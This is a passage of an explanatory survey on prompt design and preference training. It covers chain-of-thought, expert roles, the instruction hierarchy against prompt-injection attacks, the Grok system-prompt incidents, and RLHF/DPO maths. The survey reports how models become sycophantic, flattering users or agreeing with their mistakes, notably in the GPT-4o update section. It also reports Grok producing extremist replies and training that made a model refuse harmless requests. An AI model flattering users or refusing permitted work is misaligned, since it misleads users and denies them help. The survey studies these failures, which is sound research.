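Five relevant examples did at least as well as 300 fixed ones, with a far shorter prompt. An automatic method for rewriting the instructions averaged about 74%.

Krazius and colleagues report no significant differences between the leading set-ups, but they compared only the best with the second best on each dataset, which does not test whether examples beat plain instructions. On elementary mathematics, accuracy rose from 54.5% without examples to 66.0% with retrieved ones, a difference they did not test for significance. On BoolQ, where each question comes with the passage that answers it, plain instructions did best, at 90.0%. Examples seem worth adding when the model would otherwise have to guess what the task requires, and of little use when the question already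 contains everything the model needs.

### Asking for reasoning

An instruction to look for something can make a model report it too often. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, asked three small models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. An instruction that drew attention to contradictions raised the share of real contradictions that Mistral-7B caught from 18.7% to 45.2%, and its overall accuracy from 62.4% to 71.0%. An instruction that stressed uncertainty made the same model miss almost every contradiction, and its accuracy fell to 52.0%. The first instruction helped because Mistral had been reporting too few contradictions. Qwen3-4B already caught 81% of them, and the same instruction raised that to 97% but barely changed its overall accuracy.

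For several years, the best-known prompting advice was to ask the model to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This should help because a model that must answer at once can do very little computation on the question. If it writes out intermediate steps, each result becomes part of the context for the next step.

Prompting a model to reason before answering helps when there are intermediate results to write down. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, except when the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

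Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania then tested whether the advice still held for newer models. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), they asked eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 25 times each under every condition. Among the five models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" improved average accuracy by between 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash), compared with an instruction to answer directly without thinking.

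That comparison overstates the technique's benefit, because many of these models write out some reasoning when nobody tells them how to answer. Part of the measured gain appears only because the comparison prompt forbade them to reason. Step-by-step prompting also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%, because longer reasoning occasionally caused errors on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly every time.

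Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, and asking these models to reason now helps much less. The request improved performance by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.3% worse. It also made responses take 20% to 80% longer. But telling a model not to reason can still hurt its performance. Krazius and colleagues' prompts generally asked for the answer alone, which may be why GPT-4o-mini did so badly on elementary mathematics.

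### Politeness, threats and tips

Advice about tone has much less evidence behind it. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first Wharton study, compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question", putting each GPQA question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times. GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions differed by up to 60 percentage points between the two wordings. But the polite wording did better on some questions and the order did better on others, so the differences evened out over the whole test. Paraphrases show the same pattern, and a user can't tell in advance which tone will work better for the next question.

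Threats and rewards did no better. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested eight additions to a prompt on five models, including a threat to kick a puppy, a complaint to HR and a tip of a trillion dollars. On GPQA, five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, about two of which would be expected by chance, and the effects were small.

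On a second test, which had 100 engineering questions, the larger effects had no common pattern. A story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by almost 10 points but had no notable effect on the other models. An email threatening to shut the model down made both Gemini models do much worse, because they responded to the email instead of the question. The main lesson for users is that a model may respond to irrelevant text in the prompt instead of the question.

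### Expert roles

Opening a prompt with "You are an expert in biology" is almost as common as asking for step-by-step reasoning. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested such roles on nine open models and 27 tasks with known correct answers. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. When another model wrote a fairly specialised role for each question, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none.

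Luz de Araujo and colleagues also added details that should not matter, such as a name or a favourite colour, and found that performance dropped by almost 30 points. That figure is for the worst name or colour in each set, so a typical user would see a smaller drop.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason's *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reported that a brief expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. Basil and colleagues' *Playing Pretend* (2025), the fourth Wharton study, also concluded that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. A role can't add knowledge that the model's weights lack, so it would probably raise scores on factual questions only by prompting the model to reason more or to format its answer correctly.

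Style and caution are different, since post-training has given models a range of styles. In Hu and colleagues' tests, expert roles raised scores for extracting information and answering science questions by about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, but lowered coding scores by about the same amount. They suggest that roles strengthen what a model learned in post-training and interfere with what it learned in pretraining. But the benchmark has only ten questions in each category, and the division isn't as neat as they suggest, since roles helped with reasoning but slightly hurt mathematics.

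The most detailed recent test used open-ended requests from real users. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which a user had given the model a role, and made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions contained the same checkable rules, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences". Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered both versions and continued the conversation with a simulated user.

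In one case, a user wanted a framework for detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The model described a generic prediction pipeline when it was given no role. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", it chose methods suited to rare cases and warned that the usual fluid treatment could endanger patients with brain injuries. Across the whole test, scores for depth of expertise rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but hardly changed in Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

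The role also made every model worse at following the rules. The share of responses that obeyed them fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 for Llama 3.3, with the others in between. A program checked whether responses followed the rules, so this result does not depend on a judge's taste, and longer answers did not explain the drop. The ratings for depth came from a Qwen model, which might have favoured other Qwen models, but judges from three other companies also found a gain in depth on a sample of 200 pairs.

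When given a role, the models also made more unsupported claims, such as statistics with no source. Ji and colleagues found that this happened because the answers were longer and more detailed, and the effect disappeared once they adjusted for length. Assigning a role may help someone who wants a thoughtful draft, but it is probably a bad choice when software needs exactly eight sentences or valid JSON.

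### Which instruction wins

A system prompt reaches the model as tokens in the same context as everything else, with special markers showing where it begins and ends. The model learns during post-training to follow the system prompt over the user's instructions, because nothing in the architecture forces it to.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one way to train a model to prioritise some instructions over others. The team ranked the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above text returned by tools such as web search. In training examples where a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with a higher one, the target answer followed both. Where they conflicted, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks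 better, by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. It also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

The ranking is a learned tendency, so it can fail. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues tested it on trivial conflicts. For example, the system prompt might ask for an answer in English and the user for one in French, or they might disagree about whether to use capitals or lower case. All six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed the system prompt in fewer than half of the conflicts. Those models date from 2024, and a deployer might want users to decide things like capitalisation. Still, a developer who relies on the system prompt for something important has good reason to test it against users who ask for the opposite.

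How much the position matters also depends on the model. Hu and colleagues put the same expert roles in either the system prompt or the user's message. Llama, which they describe as heavily trained on system prompts, gained more and lost less when the role was in the system prompt. The position made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral.

System prompts can strengthen safety behaviour too. When Hu and colleagues gave a model the role of "Safety Monitor", its refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get round safety training, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. That is a rise of about 0.8 in log-odds, close to the effect of the claude.ai prompt on Opus 5's harmless rate, though the models and tests differ.

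The effect of a system prompt also depends on what the model has learned in training. Two of the models Hu and colleagues tested had lost their habit of refusing after further training on another model's reasoning, with no safety examples. They refused none of the harmful requests under any role, including the Safety Monitor.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed that a few lines of text can change the behaviour of a model used by millions of people. The company's chatbot, Grok, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about unrelated subjects, including baseball.

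Outsiders suspected that the prompt was responsible before xAI confirmed it. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that somebody had probably hard-coded the answers, because they were so similar whatever the question. Some users got Grok to say that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real, but this was weaker evidence because models can produce false explanations of their own behaviour.

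xAI posted a statement the next day. It said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor the bot around the clock. It did not name the person responsible. Musk, who grew up in South Africa and had often made similar claims himself, attracted a good deal of speculation, but nothing in xAI's statement settles the matter.

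The second incident, on 8 July, was worse. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to users. Because xAI by then published Grok's prompts, reporters could check them for a cause. The Verge and other outlets pointed to an instruction, added two days earlier, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction that evening, which made it look like the cause.

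xAI's own explanation, posted on 12 July, blamed different text. According to the company, an update to code upstream of the bot had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, and the underlying language model had not changed. Its engineers removed parts of the instructions in a series of experiments and identified the lines responsible. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread with extremist posts, xAI said, the bot had therefore matched the extremists when it should have declined to answer.

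xAI's account is the stronger of the two because removing lines and rerunning the model is a better test than noticing which line is new. But the company published no figures from its experiments, and outsiders could not repeat them. The newer line may also have contributed.

Both accounts attribute the change to instructions, not training. By contrast, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering that April. xAI could undo its change within a day. However, the prompt only partly explains Grok's replies, because none of the lines that xAI identified mentions Hitler or Jews. The lines were instructions to be blunt and to match the thread, and the content about Hitler and Jews came from Grok's weights.

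## How preference labels become model behaviour

Preference training can turn a slight lean in raters' choices between pairs of answers into something a model does almost every time.

### From a click to a changed answer

Suppose a user writes that they are leaving their job to sell candles online and asks what the model thinks of the plan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses the prompt like this:

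1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers. One praises the plan, and the other asks how much money the user has saved.
2. A rater reads both and clicks on the better one. This preference label records the choice but not the reason for it.
3. The developer trains a reward model on many such labels. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for an answer.
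4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward, and the reward for A minus the reward for the other answer equals the log-odds that a rater prefers A. A difference of 0 means raters split evenly, a difference of 0.8 means they prefer A 69% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. If y₊ is the chosen answer and y₋ the rejected one, training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

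Step 4 needs a brake, because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that the original model writes. Its scores for very different answers may be meaningless. The developer therefore maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are. A large β makes it expensive to move away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

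π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of answer y to prompt x is its old probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues' contribution was to use this formula to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all the labelled pairs:

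L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

If the rater preferred the reply praising the candle business to the one asking about savings, one DPO step makes the first reply slightly more probable and the second slightly less. The step is smaller when the model already favours the chosen reply and larger when it favours the rejected one. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on summaries and dialogue. With either method, the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on the rater's choice about candles also slightly changes its replies about poems and tax returns.

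### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters choosing between otherwise equally good answers prefer the one that opens with a compliment 69% of the time, and the model already opens 45% of its answers this way. A 69% preference is a reward gap of 0.8, so training multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.8/β). The odds start at 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is exp(1.6), or about 5, and the share of answers that open with a compliment rises to 80%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(8), or nearly 3,000, and almost every answer opens with one.

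The table also shows what would happen if raters were almost indifferent.

| β | Share if raters prefer compliments 69% of the time | Share if they prefer them 52.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 69% |

Raters chose against the compliment almost a third of the time in the first case, yet the model trained with the lowest β nearly always gives one. The reward model reflects how strongly raters prefer one response over another, and the next step trains the language model to increase that reward within the limit set by β. This training adds the reward gap between two responses, divided by β, to the log-odds of the model producing the higher-reward one.

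DPO reaches the same result by a different route. The 69% of pairs in which the compliment won push the model towards compliments, and the other 31% push it away. Each pair's push weakens as training raises the odds of the response its label favours. The two sides balance when β times the change in log-odds equals 0.8, because each pair in the majority then pushes with a weight of 0.31 and each pair in the minority with a weight of 0.69, which makes the totals equal. With β at 0.1, the log-odds have to change by 8 to reach that balance.

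Real training only approximates this optimum, and real answers differ in many ways at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result. At the optimum, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the original model's answers. When training changes the model only slightly, the behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't.

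The majority preference among raters doesn't always determine which way training moves the model. The average reward gap depends on the average log-odds of the preference, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. Those answers win 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so gentle training would make the model agree with mistakes slightly less.

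The reward model's preferences can also differ from the raters'. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on altered answers to 100 questions from a public chatbot site. The models' preferences were fairly close to people's for structured answers, with miscalibration of about 15%, but miscalibration was above 50% for both vague answers and jargon-heavy ones.

### What preference datasets contain

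Unlike in the compliment example, developers often don't know which feature the raters liked, because a label shows only which answer won. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such features without guessing them in advance.

The preferences that a dataset can measure are distinct from those that its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference only if its paired answers differ in that respect. If both answers always use bullet points, the labels can't show whether raters like bullet points, however many people take part. Raters express a preference when such a difference also predicts which answer wins.

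The team first turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of features. This one could use 32 features in total and about four for each pair of answers.

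A language model was then given five pairs with high values of a feature and described what set the answers apart, for example "uses emojis". Another model applied each description to 300 new pairs, and the team dropped descriptions that didn't match the feature's values. Neither step uses the labels, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate it.

The last step estimates how each feature relates to the choice:

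P(A wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

where z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in length. Including ℓ keeps a general taste for long answers from making every feature of long answers look popular.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, contains votes by visitors to a public site. HH-RLHF contains choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and the Reddit dataset uses upvotes. The other four are PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.

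PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but they measure different things. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ in content, such as whether they stress community or technology.

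The features predicted choices moderately well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They also matched 60% of the explanations that Community Alignment's annotators had written for their choices, while randomly chosen features matched 33%. The features were less successful on HH-RLHF, where they captured only 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, compared with 93% on LMArena.

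Raters in nearly every dataset liked direct answers and clear formatting, but they disagreed sharply about refusals:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |
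| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |

Each figure is the difference between answer A's win rate when A has more of the feature and its win rate when answer B has more. A drop of 31 points therefore means that a refusal beats a compliant answer roughly 35% of the time, if neither position otherwise has an advantage. Similarly, LMArena's 19-point preference for headings, lists and bold type means that formatted answers win about 60% of the time. If a model formatted 45% of its answers this way, training it on that preference alone with β at 0.1 would in theory raise the share to 97%.

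Flippant jokes also made an answer more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and LMArena datasets, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several datasets for preference training, and Movva and colleagues warn that opposite preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

### Changing a thousand labels

LMArena voters dislike refusals, even in many cases where refusing was right. The team read the pairs with the strongest refusal feature. Typically, one answer declined a toxic request and the other fulfilled it, and voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. The team then swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on the altered data.

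RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. A model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels swapped, the model scored 46.2% on those questions and showed no significant loss on the others, which included mathematics and instruction following.

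Swapping the labels also reordered the models on LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks them by the same votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The experiment is good evidence that these labels caused the reward model's poor safety score, since the labels were what changed. But it did not extend to training a chatbot with the reward model, and the improved reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The swapped labels also no longer record what LMArena's voters wanted, so a developer who uses them is overruling the voters.

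The features Movva and colleagues identified correlate with raters' choices but may not have caused them. In Community Alignment, stressing environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point drop in win rate, although 75% of the annotators called themselves centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, a user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Annotators probably disliked the irrelevant advice rather than environmentalism itself. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to answers about sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

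*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of someone who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People know without thinking that the reason is probably Brown's small classes, not its place in the alphabet, but the standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

One method is to have a language model list sensible reasons for choices of a given kind, and then fit people's preferences using only those reasons. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 participants, this method predicted new choices better. Letting participants correct the inferred reasons improved the predictions further.

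### Sycophancy before GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and researchers suspected early on that human feedback encouraged it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

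The team tested whether raters were responsible by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then predicting the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

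Optimising for preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues took the reward model Anthropic had built to train Claude 2 and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. When it chose from more answers, its picks were less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and fine-tuning probably contributed too.

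The reward model also sometimes scored persuasive false answers above true ones. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions, and the reward model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The test was hard because the team had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates as the one a similar reward model scored highest. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

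### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, a change it credits with quickly reducing much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

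OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, explained that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

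In an invented example, the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery, and the thumbs signal adds 2 because users enjoy it. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, flattery loses 0.4 points overall. If its weight falls to 60%, flattery gains 0.2 points. For a model that originally flattered in 45% of its answers, training with β at 0.1 would lower the share to about 1% with the first set of weights and raise it to 86% with the second. A moderate change in the weights can reverse the behaviour because the two signals partly cancel and training amplifies the difference.

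OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop it. The automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. Its trials with users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a trial that counts thumbs-ups will make a flattering model look like an improvement, so these trials were unlikely to expose a fault in the new reward signal.

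OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It also reported that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

### What later studies found

Engineers at Meta tested a similar reward signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

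In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so with too much weight on hearts the model learned to write "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart model also tended to penalise justified refusals.

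Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. If that was the rate before training, a 28% increase adds roughly one heart for every 3,600 messages. The minority of users who ever click on anything can change the tone of the answers that everyone gets.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same kind of pressure in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and for each one they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as their theory predicted.

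They also derived the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This change is a fixed penalty for agreeing with a false claim. In the compliment example, the equivalent penalty would be 0.8, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. They did not train a model with this penalty, and using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when users only imply their beliefs.

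In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) directly challenge the idea that raters simply like flattery, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The same gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

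Even a weak preference can do harm, because training can amplify it. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, which is close to LMArena's preference for formatting. The damage depends on the reward model. If it can tell true claims from false ones, it can learn to reward agreement only with the true ones. Otherwise, it may learn to reward agreement in general, even if the raters only wanted the model to confirm what was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so they couldn't test which happens. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that current reward models do some of each.

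Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Opus wrote that the grader should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model with an LLM judge that followed such instructions. After 1,000 steps, the Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the judge favoured the opposite values. The team had picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, and for 20 random values the effect went in both directions, so the result points to a possible cause of sycophancy but doesn't show how common it is.

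Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question had a larger effect in the tests. It increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy gets worse when raters judge answers to their own questions, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer the answer that repeats it. The existing datasets give conflicting evidence. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and Community Alignment's annotators started their own conversations. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

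## Who labels, on what scale, and how disagreement is handled

Anyone who builds a preference dataset has to decide who rates the answers, what instructions and scale the raters use, and what to do when they disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied several of these decisions within one set of ratings, so the effects of those decisions are roughly comparable.

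### One set of ratings, several comparisons

The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from an "uncensored" model with no safety filtering, which was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each answer, and 85% of the time they did not all give it the same rating.

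Ali and colleagues then formed pairs of higher-rated and lower-rated answers and used DPO to fine-tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini graded the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. One comparison replaced DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other.

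| Choice | Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' gender | Women or men | 0.035 (toxicity) |
| Raters' ethnicity | White or Black | 0.046 (emotional awareness) |
| Raters' politics | Liberal or conservative | 0.049 (emotional awareness) |
| Scale | Five points or two | 0.044 (toxicity) |
| Disagreement | Keep all ratings or take a majority vote | 0.084 (toxicity) |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 (toxicity), 0.055 (emotional awareness) |

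Models trained on ratings from women were less toxic, and those trained on ratings from White or liberal participants were more emotionally aware. The groups had also rated the answers differently. Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but that figure refers to odds, so a 40% chance of calling an answer toxic would fall to about 35%.

A difference in strictness alone should have little effect on the trained model, because DPO uses only which answer in a pair scored higher. A group that marked every answer a little more harshly than another would produce nearly the same pairs. For the models to differ much, the groups would have to rank the answers differently, and people within each group disagreed a great deal about the ranking. Agreement about toxicity within the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect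 agreement.

### Whether technical choices matter more

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices have stronger effects than the raters' demographics. Their results support this for how disagreement is handled and for the training method, but hardly for the rating scale, whose effect of 0.044 falls within the range of effects for rater groups. On emotional awareness, even the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered only slightly more than the raters' politics.

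The paper's headline figures make the gap look wider because they use different units. The paper reports the effects of rater groups in percentage points, at most 5.0, but describes keeping all ratings as 53% more effective than majority voting, which is an advantage of 8.4 points. The group comparisons also used less data. Only 138 participants were Black, which gives about 690 ratings of emotional awareness, compared with 5,475 in the whole dataset, and the team used a matching number from White participants. A model trained on fewer examples usually changes less, so larger groups might have produced a larger difference.

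The methods for handling disagreement also left different amounts of data. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training pairs each method produced, but the number of labels follows from the design and the rate of disagreement.

| Method | Approximate number of labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
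| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 250 | 0.039 |

Requiring a consensus discarded about 85% of the answers, so it may have done poorly because too little data was left. A lack of data doesn't explain why majority voting also did badly, because averaging leaves just as many labels as majority voting and came within 0.013 of the result from keeping every answer.

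A more likely reason is that three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, so the majority vote becomes a random pick among them. Suppose one answer gets toxicity ratings of 2, 4 and 5, and another gets 1, 2 and 3. Averaging always ranks the first as more toxic. Picking one rating at random for each answer ranks them correctly seven times in nine. In the experiment, majority voting was barely better than using a single rater.

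In Ali and colleagues' experiment, averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though an average doesn't show whether raters disagreed. The result is therefore better evidence for using everyone's ratings than for preserving the differences between them, though Ali and colleagues interpret it as evidence that disagreement is informative.

The comparison of scales has a similar flaw. The team created the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ones and dropping those that were neutral, so the two-point version had less data. The conversion also created ties between answers rated "agree" and answers rated "strongly agree", and DPO can't use ties.

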